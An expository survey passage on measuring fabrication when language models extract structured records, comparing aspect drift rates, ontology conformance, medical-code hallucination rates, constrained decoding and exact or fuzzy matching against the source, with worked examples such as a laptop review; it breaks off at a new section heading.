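# Measuring fabrication in language-model information extraction: aspect drift, faithfulness metrics and how they compare

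## What it means for a model to fabricate while extracting

Information extraction turns free text, called the source, into structured records, such as the fields of a form, the rows of a table or short statements that a program can sort and count. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a notice in which Ford recalls certain Bronco vehicles because the rearview camera image may stay on the screen after the driver shifts out of reverse. The extracted record has two fields, the manufacturer and a summary of the defect. With records from a few thousand notices, an engineer can find which parts fail most often without reading every notice.

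People increasingly do this job with a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write more of it, one small piece at a time. The user gives the model the source, a prompt that describes the job in plain language, and a schema, which specifies the fields of the record and the type of value each one takes (text, a number, yes or no), and the model writes out the record. Because the schema specifies only the record's form, software can force the model to fill a field called "manufacturer" with text but cannot ensure that the text is correct. Megahed and colleagues warn that a well-formed record with every field present may still hold incorrect information. The model fabricates when it puts content in the record that the source does not support.

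This need not happen often. In the same work, four reviewers checked the records that two small, cheap models had extracted from thirty recall notices. Of their 720 ratings of individual fields, 98.6% were "fully correct". But recall notices are fairly direct documents, and fabrication is only one of several ways a field can be wrong.

### Tagging and generating

Older extraction systems were mostly taggers, which attach a label to each word of the source. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) uses the example sentence "Turing was born in London". A tagger would label "Turing" as a person, "London" as a place and the other three words as irrelevant. It may miss Turing or label London as a person, but every item it returns is a piece of the sentence with a known position.

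A generative model builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it picks each token from its entire vocabulary. The source text influences each choice but doesn't restrict the model to words that appear in the source.

Mullick, Fyshe and Ghanem (2022) noticed the difference early, in *Discriminative Models Can Still Outperform Generative Models in Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis*. Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the task of finding which features of a product or service, called aspects, a reviewer has an opinion about, and whether the opinion is favourable. In "Service was good at the restaurant, but food was not", the aspects are service (positive) and food (negative). Mullick and colleagues compared a system that picks out stretches of the review with a generator that writes the aspects and sentiments itself. The generator scored higher in four of five tests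 when the training and test reviews shared a language and a domain, which partly explains why the field moved to generators.

The problem arose when the training and test languages differed. After training on English restaurant reviews, the generator tended to output English aspects for Spanish reviews, using words that appeared nowhere in the input sentence. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are correct with the share of correct answers it finds, was 42.79 out of 100, compared with 54.42 for the system that could only pick words from the text.

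Their remedy was to mask the absent words. Before each choice, a language model computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Setting the logit zᵢ to minus infinity for every token that does not occur in the input sentence makes exp(zᵢ) zero, so the model can never pick that token. With this mask, the English-to-Spanish score rose from 42.79 to 58.41. On English restaurant reviews with English training data, the mask made no real difference (74.17 without it, 74.02 with it), and it brought a statistically significant gain in only 16% of all settings. In most of the others, the generator was presumably already using only words from the sentence, so the mask had little to remove.

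A mask on single words also leaves their order free, so the model can still join words from opposite ends of a review into a phrase the reviewer never wrote. Later methods close this gap. Semin and colleagues observe that generators have no built-in way to point at their input and tend to "fix" a text while copying it, by correcting typos, capital letters or even factual mistakes. Their method therefore allows only continuous stretches of the source. Štulc and Drchal (2026), in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling*, make the model reproduce the whole input and allow it to add only valid tags. The guarantee held in all but 0.022% of 255,312 runs, whereas a prompting-based method lost 8.5% of its proposed passages because it could not locate them in the text. The remaining mistakes were about which passages to tag.

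One can restrict a generator to words that appear in the source, but many extraction tasks require words that don't. A category from a fixed list, a date in a standard format or a "yes" in a yes-or-no field may be correct without appearing in the source. Letting a model write such values also makes it possible for the model to fabricate them.

### Neighbouring faults

Fabrication is content in an extracted record that the source does not support. Megahed and colleagues give the example of a maintenance report that records that a motor overheated but does not give the cause. If the schema has a field for the root cause, the correct entry is "unknown". Entering "cooling system failure" would be a fabrication, although a plausible one, because failed cooling can make a motor overheat.

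Most researchers would call this a hallucination, but they use the word for many things. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 64 studies in which people judged machine-written text for hallucinations. Five papers gave no definition of hallucination, and in eleven it was unclear what the judges had compared the text with. Far more papers compared the text with the source than with anything else, and only seven used outside knowledge.

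Omission is the reverse error, in which the record lacks something that the source contains and the task asks for. Some taxonomies also class it as hallucination. *HAD* (2025), which presents language models for detecting hallucinations, lists "information omission" as a type alongside "baseless information". Counting fabrication and omission separately is useful in practice because a combined count would not show which error a model had made. For example, a model that returns an empty record omits everything the task asks for without fabricating anything.

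A real value can also end up in the wrong place, as when a pupil in Class 1 appears under Class 2 with the right name and grade. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) isolated this fault with a task that involves no free text. Models were given 48 records and explicit rules for arranging them in a nested structure, a job that a simple program does perfectly. Gemma 4 12B, a mid-sized open model, kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them where they belonged. The larger Gemma 4 31B scored 99.9% on both counts. A check that only looks for each value in the source would pass almost all of the 12B model's output, but listing the pupil under Class 2 amounts to a statement that the source does not support. Misplacement is therefore clearly distinct from fabrication when single values are checked, but less so when the record is read as a whole.

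Whether an extracted value is faithful to the document is a separate question from whether it is true of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers "Paris", its answer is true but unfaithful. For extraction, the correct value is "Mars", because the purpose is to record what the document says. Someone who extracts records from customer complaints, for example, wants to know what the customers wrote, including their mistakes.

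### Contradicting the source and adding to it

A fabricated value is usually called intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source doesn't contain. These terms come from research on summarization. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support, except paraphrases and anything a reader could infer.

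One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and mentioned Sadiq Khan as his likely Labour rival. One system's summary referred to "former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor but does not say that he had held it. Another system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which is an extrinsic error because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A third system added that the election was in 2016, which is also extrinsic, although the year is correct. More than 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

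Those summarizers are long out of date, so their error rates (over 70% of summaries contained a hallucination) are a poor guide to current models. Still, the system with a mechanism for copying words from the article had the lowest share of summaries with extrinsic errors among the four systems, 63.3%. It also had the highest share with intrinsic errors, 19.9%, though the others were close. Copying helps keep out words that aren't in the article, but it doesn't prevent a system from combining the article's own words wrongly.

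Maynez and colleagues classified hallucinations by whether the material comes from inside or outside the document. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) classifies them by their relation to the source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, and extrinsic ones cannot be verified from it. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying they rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A sentence about Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, is extrinsic.

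More recently, Bang and colleagues redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as any inconsistency with the input, including additions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the new definitions, while *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), which deals with medical notes, keeps the old ones. The old definitions are more useful for extraction, because the new ones would classify every fabrication in a record as intrinsic.

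### The laptop review

A short case from Nie and Sun (2025), in *HADSF*, brings most of this together. HADSF is a method for turning product reviews into triples, which are three-part records of an aspect, an opinion and a sentiment, for use in recommender systems. In the case study, the reviewer begins with praise: "The laptop is incredibly fast and lightweight." Two complaints follow. One is that "the battery life is too short for long hours of work", the other that "the price feels a bit high for its features". From this Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, extracted three triples:

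| Aspect | Opinion | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| price | "Good quality for price" | positive |
| performance | "incredibly fast" | positive |
| price | "and the price feels a bit high" | negative |

(The model scored the sentiments as 1, 1 and 0. Another example in the same case study uses −1 for a complaint, so the 0 is a little odd, but the opinion it belongs to is clearly negative.)

The model invented "good quality for price", which appears nowhere in the review. Nie and Sun attribute such inventions to flawed worked examples in the prompt. Even if the laptop is good value, the record is unfaithful because the reviewer didn't say so. The model also left out the low weight and the short battery life. These count as omissions only if the task asks for every opinion in the review, and not if it uses a fixed list of aspects that doesn't cover them. A program that adds up the sentiments in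 this output will count equal praise and criticism of the price and no complaint about the battery.

The invented opinion is hard to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. It is extrinsic in origin, since neither "good" nor "quality" occurs in the review. But it also seems to contradict the review, which makes it look intrinsic, because someone who finds the price a bit high for the features is not praising the value for money. The mask of Mullick and colleagues would have blocked the phrase, but it would also have blocked "performance", a reasonable aspect for "incredibly fast" that does not occur in the review either.

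Detecting such an invention automatically requires something to compare the record with. In *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out that a summary can be checked against its source alone, whereas an answer to an open question must be checked against a known correct answer. Extraction permits both kinds of comparison, and its fixed format adds another. If the model must choose from a fixed list of aspects, relations or codes, evaluators can count the entries that fall outside the list, as Nie and Sun do for aspects with their Aspect Drift Rate. Evaluators can also search the source for a passage worded like each extracted opinion, which is the idea behind Nie and Sun's Opinion Fidelity Rate. They can ask a person or another model whether the meaning of the source supports each triple, even if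 the wording differs. Where people have already made the correct record by hand, evaluators can compare the model's record with it, value by value.

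## Fabrication as leaving the permitted vocabulary

The simplest of these comparisons is between the model's output and the fixed list, or permitted vocabulary, without using the source. On this view, the model fabricates whenever it writes an entry that isn't on the list.

Fabrication is worth measuring this way because looking up an entry in a list gives the same answer every time, takes almost no computation, and doesn't require anyone to read the source or write an answer key. People may disagree about whether a reviewer thinks a laptop is good value, but not about whether "price" is on a list of fifteen aspects. The result also matters in practice, because the program that receives the records usually has no place for anything that isn't on the list. A billing system, for example, can't use a procedure code that its catalogue lacks, however sensible the code looks.

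### Codes that do not exist

This view is most convincing in medical coding. SNOMED CT is a standard catalogue of clinical concepts, such as disorders, findings and procedures, each with its own numerical code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 (all since superseded) to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They define the hallucination rate as the share of output codes that do not exist in the March 2025 US release, which was current when they ran the tests.

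When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, between 10.89% and 19.34% of all the codes they wrote did not exist. Counting each distinct code once raises the range to about 19% to 55%, because the models repeated invented codes less often than real ones. Gaps in the catalogue don't explain the invented codes, because 13.57% to 19.34% of codes were still nonexistent when the researchers gave the models only phrases that had a code in the answer key.

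Software could have caught most of these invented codes without looking them up in the catalogue. The last digit of every SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the other digits, and in most set-ups over 99% of the invented codes had the wrong one.

The study also shows the advantage of a metric that needs no annotation. Born and colleagues work for a company that has its own coding system, which they used to help build the answer key. They acknowledge that this favours their system in any comparison of accuracy. This bias doesn't affect the hallucination rate, which anyone can compute from the models' output and the published catalogue.

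Even here, the evaluator has to decide which codes belong on the list. Between 3% and 5% of the distinct codes were retired SNOMED CT codes. The release still lists these as inactive, and the hallucination rate evidently excludes most of them. GPT-5.2 also sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests and other measurements. For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, it gave 787-2, which is the valid LOINC code for that measurement. For the same text it also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both count as hallucinations and are useless to a system that reads SNOMED CT, but only the second misidentifies what was measured.

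### How HADSF builds its vocabulary

Product reviews have no official catalogue of aspects, so Nie and Sun had to make one before they could measure how often a model leaves it. HADSF builds the vocabulary from the reviews themselves:

1. It draws five random samples, each with 20% of the reviews.
2. For each sample, a language model (Llama 3.3-70B) condenses the reviews into a dense summary and then lists the aspects that the summary mentions.
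3. A sentence encoder converts every distinct aspect into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then groups the aspects whose vectors are close. "Ambiance", "atmosphere" and "environment", for example, express the same idea and belong in one cluster.
4. From each cluster, HADSF keeps one aspect as the representative and drops the rest.

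To choose the representative of a cluster C, HADSF computes a score for each aspect a in it:

score(a) = Σ_b w(b) · cos(a, b)

The sum runs over all the aspects b in the cluster, cos(a, b) is the similarity of the two vectors, and w(b) is the number of times b occurred divided by the total for the cluster. The method chooses the aspect with the highest score, which is the one closest in meaning to the rest of its cluster, with common wordings counting for more than rare ones.

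The finished list, which Nie and Sun call A*, is short. They tried lists of 5, 10, 15 and 20 aspects, and their recommender systems performed best with 10 or 15. The list also seems fairly stable, since the top 20 aspects from a 20% sample of the reviews overlapped by 90% with those from the full set.

In the second stage, a model receives the list, the listed aspects that came up in earlier reviews by the same user or of the same item, and the review itself. It then extracts the triples. The list is only part of the prompt, so the model can ignore it. The Aspect Drift Rate (ADR) measures how often it does:

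ADR = (1/|S|) Σ_s (number of aspects in s that are not in A*) / |s|

Here S is the set of extracted records, one for each review, and |s| is the number of triples in record s. Suppose a model extracts four triples from one review and one triple from another. One of the four has an aspect outside the list, and so does the single triple. The shares of off-list aspects are 1/4 and 1, so ADR, their mean, is 0.625, although only two of the five aspects are off the list. Because every review counts equally, a stray aspect weighs more in a short record than in a long one.

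If the model extracts nothing from a review, the share is 0/0, which is undefined. Nie and Sun give no rule for this case. Counting it as 0 would give a perfect score to a model that never extracts anything. Skipping the review would mean scoring the model only on reviews from which it extracted something. Either way, extracting nothing carries no penalty unless the evaluator also counts omissions.

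Nie and Sun computed ADR for ten open models on three sets of reviews, partly to see how it relates to errors in predicted ratings. ADR ranged from 0.0042, for Qwen2.5-32B on Yelp restaurant reviews, to 0.1606, for Llama 3.1-8B on reviews of industrial and scientific products. This means that about 0.4% to 16% of the aspects in a typical record were off the list.

Larger models didn't always drift less. On the industrial reviews, the Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters had ADRs of 0.0465, 0.1606 and 0.0242. Reasoning before answering seems to reduce drift more reliably than size does. Two models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, had lower ADR than ordinary models of the same size on all three sets. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning also lowered ADR, while prompts with worked examples and no reasoning gave the highest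 values. Reasoning may help because the model goes through the allowed aspects and matches each opinion to one of them before it writes the record, as it does in one of the published outputs.

All these values depend on the list. If the clustering step keeps "ambiance" and drops "atmosphere", the formula counts "atmosphere" in a model's output as drift, even though HADSF treated the two words as equivalent a stage earlier. ADR counts such synonyms the same way as real aspects missing from the list and aspects the model made up.

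### Ontology conformance in Text2KGBench

The same idea appeared earlier in research on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. An ontology specifies which types of things and which relations a graph may contain. *Text2KGBench* (Mihindukulasooriya, Tiwari and colleagues, 2023) gave models a small ontology and a sentence, and asked them to extract the facts in the sentence using only the ontology's relations. The benchmark has 29 ontologies and about 18,000 sentences. The models tested, Vicuna-13B and Alpaca-LoRA-13B, are now outdated, but the metrics are still in use.

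There are seven of them. Precision, recall and F1 compare the extracted triples with an answer key, and all three are zero if the output is empty. Ontology conformance is the share of extracted triples whose relation is in the permitted vocabulary. The other three metrics are hallucination rates, one for each part of the triple. A subject or an object counts as hallucinated if it appears neither in the sentence nor among the ontology's concepts, after software has reduced words to their stems so that "America" matches "American". A relation counts as hallucinated if it isn't on the ontology's list. That makes the last rate the mirror image of conformance:

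relation hallucination = 1 − ontology conformance

The benchmark therefore reports one measurement under two names, while the subject and object rates mostly measure something else, namely whether the words are in the source. These can point in opposite directions. The results for Vicuna-13B on four of the ontologies were:

| Ontology | Conformance | Relation hallucination | Subject hallucination | Object hallucination | F1 |
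|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Nature | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Culture | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Space | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Vicuna scored much better on conformance for films than for nature, but much worse on the two checks against the sentence. About a quarter of the subjects and a quarter of the objects it extracted for films were missing from the text. Its F1 was the same for both. Culture had the lowest conformance of the four, although Vicuna's F1 was higher there than on films. The metrics did agree on Space.

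Two published errors show how this happens. One sentence describes Walt Disney and Ub Iwerks as co-directors of *The Gallopin' Gaucho*. The model extracted the film, "directed" and Walt Disney. That matches the sentence's meaning, but the triple fails the conformance check because the ontology calls the relation "director". Another sentence says that the film *Aparajito* won the Golden Lion and the Critics Award at the Venice Film Festival. The model wrongly recorded that *Aparajito* received the award "Venice Film Festival". This triple passes the conformance check and all three hallucination checks because the relation is on the list and both names are in the sentence.

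A stricter conformance metric might have caught the second error, because the film ontology requires the object of this relation to be an award, and a festival isn't one. But Chepurova, Bulatov and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoOntic* that the metric checks only the names of relations, and they leave checking the types of subjects and objects for later work. They also note that a system working without the benchmark's list may find valid facts missing from the benchmark's annotations, so they count extra triples separately rather than as errors.

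The first triple would still count as a hallucination under any such refinement. The rule that excludes it is still in use. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) classes "driven by" as a hallucinated relation because it isn't on the list of permitted relations, even though the phrase appears in the source report.

### Scoring the laptop review

The laptop record contains three triples, with the aspects "price", "performance" and "price". Assuming both words are on the list, no aspect is outside it, and ADR is 0/3 = 0. The record gets a perfect score despite its invented opinion, "Good quality for price", because ADR covers only aspects.

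Suppose the model had extracted the complaint about the battery instead of inventing praise, with "battery life" as the aspect. Every triple would then be faithful to the review, but ADR would rise to 1/3 if "battery life" weren't on the list. Such gaps are likely when a list has only 10 or 15 aspects for a whole product category. The model could avoid the penalty by dropping the complaint or by filing it under "performance", which is vaguer but on the list.

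### Forcing the model to stay on the list

Constrained decoding can also rule out such departures altogether. It works like the mask that Mullick and colleagues used, except that the schema, rather than the words of the review, determines which tokens are available. As Geng, Cooper and colleagues explain in *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), the software blocks every token that could no longer lead to a valid record before the model chooses the next one. If the schema lists the permitted aspects, the model can only write one of them in full.

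The blocked tokens' probability goes to the remaining ones. If p(t) is the model's original probability for token t, and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all the allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

p′(t) = p(t) / Z

and that of a blocked token is 0. Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each aspect is a single token and that the list contains only price, performance and design. The model has reached the complaint about the battery, and it gives "battery life" a probability of 0.90, "performance" 0.06, "price" 0.03 and "design" 0.01. Blocking "battery life" leaves Z = 0.10. The new probabilities are 0.6 for performance, 0.3 for price and 0.1 for design. The model now has a three-in-ten chance of recording the short battery life as a complaint about the price. ADR will be 0 whichever aspect it picks.

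In practice, the guarantee depends on whether the software supports the schema. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding systems on thousands of schemas from real projects. For schemas with 100 to 500 fields, the open-source system Guidance produced valid output for only 69% of those it accepted. OpenAI's system produced valid output for every schema it accepted, but it accepted only 9% of the schemas in that range. The guarantee is now reliable for simpler schemas. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) gave five small models fourteen tasks, including extracting fields from a receipt and a business card. Between 78.6% and 100% of a model's outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with either of two constrained-decoding systems.

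The contents improved too. The lowest accuracy score rose from 0.771 to 0.929 with one system and 0.943 with the other. Part of the gain came from receipts, where two models had written prices as text and the constraint turned them into numbers. But valid output could still be meaningless. In a task that involved sending an email, one model filled in every required field and got full marks with an email whose body was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

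Some evidence suggests that constraints can make the values worse. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) compared asking for a structured format in the prompt with enforcing it during decoding, using models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Across a set of small puzzles, enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

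Ray's second test is closer to extraction. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn a request for a meeting into a calendar entry with a date, a start time, a duration, an attendee and a topic. Both methods produced valid entries every time, but 48.0% of the entries were correct with enforcement, compared with 91.5% without it. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo produced an entry of 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

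In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) dispute the general lesson. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and found that constrained decoding matched or beat free generation when the prompt and the required format were the same. They argue that most of the losses in earlier studies came from comparing different prompts and formats. Geng and colleagues also found small gains from constraints on three reasoning tasks. One of Ray's models improved under constraints too, and the loss Ray found was concentrated in one field of one very small model, so it seems more likely to be specific to that set-up than general. Constraints probably don't harm the values much when the comparison is fair.

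Nguyen and colleagues support their finding with a short proof, and its one assumption matters a great deal here. Let Y be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens, and let Z₁ to Z_T be the sums of allowed probability at each step. If the constraint permits Y, then

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

Z is at most 1, so the correct answer becomes at least as likely as before. If the constraint excludes Y, the probability of Y falls to 0. Nguyen and colleagues say that the assumption usually holds in practice, because most constraints fix the format and let the answer take any value. A permitted vocabulary, however, constrains the answer itself. In the worked example above, the probability of "battery life" fell from 0.90 to 0, so no model, however capable, could have output it.

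### Real codes, wrongly used

A full list doesn't solve the problem either, since the model can choose the wrong entry. In one case from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), the decoder accepted LOW, MID or HIGH for a wind-strength setting, and the model picked a wrong one.

In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 a hundred reports of operations on meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain, and asked for the German procedure codes that hospitals use for billing. They counted codes that don't exist, which they called "nonsense" hallucinations, separately from existing codes that don't match the report, which they called "misuse" hallucinations. Averaged over five versions of the task,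 there were 18.8 nonsense and 15.6 misuse hallucinations per hundred reports, so checking the codes against the catalogue would have caught slightly more than half of the hallucinations. Misuse affected more reports (13%, compared with 6.2% for nonsense) and is more likely to go unnoticed and cause miscoding.

The five versions differed in what the model received along with the report:

| Extra material | Reports coded correctly (of 100) | Hallucinations of both kinds |
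|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 105 |
| Official code catalogue | 44 | 51 |
| Rules for coding meningioma surgery | 79 | 8 |
| Sample phrases with their codes | 70 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 6 |

Giving the model the 662-page catalogue halved its hallucinations without increasing the number of correctly coded reports. A team that tracked only hallucinations would have thought the problem was half solved, but accuracy improved only when the model learned how to apply the codes. These results come from one model and one type of operation at one hospital. A report also counted as correct only if every part of its coding was right, so the catalogue may have brought improvements that the accuracy figure doesn't show.

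In the SNOMED CT study, Born and colleagues tried a version in which the model picked out a phrase, software retrieved the five concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose among them. For GPT-5.2, the share of nonexistent codes fell from 13.61% to zero, but precision also fell, from 72.25% to 15.59%. Judged by hallucination rate alone, this was the best version of GPT-5.2 in the study. The retrieval step was basic and untuned, so a better one might lose much less precision. Even without retrieval, when the models received the exact phrases to code, only 35% to 52% of the real codes they returned were correct.

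### What conformance is necessary for

Those who use these metrics can reply that nobody meant them to be used alone. Nie and Sun introduce ADR together with the Opinion Fidelity Rate, which compares each opinion with the wording of the review, and call the two complementary. Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues report conformance alongside two checks against the sentence and three against an answer key. Chavan describes conformance to a schema as necessary but not sufficient for a correct record. If that is right, the laptop record is no objection to ADR, which correctly confirmed that the aspects were on the list, because the Opinion Fidelity Rate is meant to catch invented opinions.

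This is a good answer to false records that pass, but it doesn't address true records that fail, such as the complaint about the battery, the director of *The Gallopin' Gaucho* or the LOINC code for red blood cells. The receiving system can use a record only if it conforms, but a record can be faithful to its source without conforming. An ADR of 0.16 could therefore mean that the model fabricated 16% of its aspects, or that it fabricated none and the list was too short.

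How well a count of out-of-vocabulary outputs measures fabrication depends on what the vocabulary consists of. A SNOMED CT code that doesn't exist has no meaning, so no discharge summary could support it, and counting such codes does count fabrications. An aspect, however, is an ordinary word or phrase that means the same thing whether or not it is on the list. If "battery life" is often among the rejected aspects, the most likely explanation is that customers often write about the battery, which can be checked by reading the reviews.

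## Fabrication as words that cannot be found in the source

Checking a model's output by reading every review is slow, but software can search the reviews quickly. On this view, the model fabricates when it writes an opinion, name or number that the search can't find in the source.

The case for this view is that extraction is meant to record what a document says, so the model should copy text rather than compose it. Anyone who doubts a copied value can check the passage it came from instead of reading the whole document. A value that wasn't copied may still be right, but confirming it means repeating the extraction by hand.

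Searching is also cheap and independent of the model. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spent about $400 extracting triples from 2,000 papers. Searching the papers for the passages that supported the triples took minutes on an ordinary processor and cost nothing extra. A text search is also unaffected by how plausible an error is, whereas a language model used as a checker tends to accept the same plausible errors that another model makes, according to *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* by Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for the software company FlowX.AI.

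Searching the source can also correct the record. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a system that extracts the facts established by criminal courts from their written opinions. After the model produces a passage, software finds the matching passage in the opinion and puts the court's own words in the record, which removes anything the model changed or added.

All this depends on how closely the words must match. The methods below are ordered from strictest to loosest, and each accepts more differences than the one before, both harmless and harmful.

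### Exact search and small allowances

The strictest test requires the same characters in the same order. A quotation fails it if a capital letter or the style of a quotation mark has changed, so most evaluators allow for a few such differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these allowances matter. Fourteen models were given 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told to support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 44.8% matched exactly. Ignoring capitals, minor symbols and formatting added 23.9 percentage points, and allowing an ellipsis in the middle added 0.3, bringing the total to 69.0%. The allowances made little difference for the larger Claude Opus 5, whose quotations matched exactly 99.5% of the time and 100% of the time with the allowances.

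A looser search first reduces each word to its stem or dictionary form, as Mihindukulasooriya and colleagues do when checking subjects and objects. "Batteries" then matches "battery", which is usually what the evaluator wants. But this can hide changes in meaning. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, trained models to copy a text while adding tags around its claims and premises. In a transcript of a US presidential debate, one model changed "We will do what we do best" to "We will do what we did best". A search on dictionary forms would accept this change, although it turns a statement about the present into one about the past.

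Elguendouze and colleagues also counted how often models altered the text they were copying. They tested three fairly old open models on a collection of student essays and sorted the alterations with several of the looser methods: dictionary forms for changed endings, a synonym database for substituted words, and fuzzy matching for spelling. GPT-2 altered 0.23% of the text and OPT 0.89%. For Llama-3 they report 7.2%, although the categories they list add up to 7.9%. Most of Llama-3's alterations were failures such as loops and malformed tags, and synonyms replaced words in only 0.28% of the text.

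These low rates depend on training. Llama-3 preserved only 32.9% of the essays' text when given instructions alone, and 55.1% when the prompt also included a worked example. Even after training, a few changes added content. For example, OPT changed "this" to "this job" in a debater's sentence, "She's been doing this for 30 years". The speaker may not have meant a job, so this is a small fabrication, and only a strict search would be sure to catch it.

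How evaluators treat altered words can also change a model's score. The strictest scoring in the study included only words that lined up exactly with the original. This inflated the score of Llama-3, which copied the text least accurately, by excluding the text it failed to copy. Its F1 fell from 0.893 to 0.845 when software realigned the texts after each alteration and scored the recovered words too. The other two models' scores hardly changed.

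### Fuzzy matching and its threshold

Fuzzy matching replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree of similarity and accepts anything above a threshold. One common measure, which *OpenNovelty* (2026) uses to check quotations from scientific papers, is

similarity = 2M / T

where M is the number of words that match in order and T is the total number of words in the two texts. Identical texts score 1 and texts with no word in common score 0. *OpenNovelty* accepts a quotation when a confidence score based on this kind of alignment is above 0.6.

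Four possible opinions about the laptop show what the measure can and can't detect. The first and third come from Llama 3.2-3B's output, and the other two are made up for comparison. The last column gives each opinion's highest similarity to any stretch of the review.

| Opinion in the record | Exact search | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "and the price feels a bit high" | found | 1.00 |
| "the price feels a bit low" | not found | 0.91 |
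| "Good quality for price" | not found | 0.40 |
| "long hours of work" | found | 1.00 |

Fuzzy matching correctly rejects the invented praise, because only "for" and "price" occur in the review, and they are far apart. But it accepts "the price feels a bit low", which differs from the review by one word and means the opposite. The last opinion passes both searches, but it is false if the model labels it as praise for the battery, because the reviewer complained that the battery does not last that long.

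Similarity matching is especially risky for numbers. Răduță and colleagues give the example of an invoice total of €1,234.56 that a model records as €1,243.56. Seven of the eight characters match in order, so the character-level similarity is 14/16, or 0.875, and the wrong amount passes a threshold of 0.8. They propose checking whether the exact amount occurs in the document, whether it stands next to a label such as "Total Due", whether it has the right format, and whether it falls in a plausible range, then combining the results. With their weights, the correct total scores 1.00 and the wrong one 0.30. The label check also helps when a number from the document is recorded in the wrong field, an error that a plain search would accept.

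Thresholds don't carry over from one measure to another. *EvidenT* (2026), a design for company assistants, compares runs of five words and keeps a passage in full if its overlap with the source is above 0.7. If a model copies a ten-word sentence but changes the fifth word, five of the sentence's six five-word runs no longer match the source, so the overlap is 1/6, or about 0.17. The same sentence scores 0.9 under the 2M/T measure. A two-word opinion such as "incredibly fast" contains no run of five words, so the five-word measure can't score it.

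Choosing the right threshold requires comparison with human judgements. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports one such comparison, for software that decides whether a cited paper is real by matching its title. At a threshold of 80%, 24 of 115 citations passed although they were invented, and one valid citation failed. At 90%, eight invented citations passed and three valid ones failed. Raising the threshold to 95% caught more invented citations but rejected more valid ones with small differences in the title, so overall accuracy stayed the same. The best threshold for titles may be wrong for opinions, which are shorter and vary more.

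Even with a tuned threshold, matching can be a weak detector. Răduță and colleagues tested a simple version on 2,700 responses by older models in which people had marked unsupported passages. Exact matching had an F1 of 0.551 at identifying responses with such passages, and adding fuzzy matching and arithmetic checks raised it to 0.556. About 35% of the responses had a marked passage, so flagging every response would have scored 0.517. This was a harsh test because two thirds of the responses were free-form answers and summaries, in which rewording is normal. The combined checks ranked responses somewhat better when the task was to describe a structured record, which is closer to extraction, but in reverse.

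### Asking the model for a quotation

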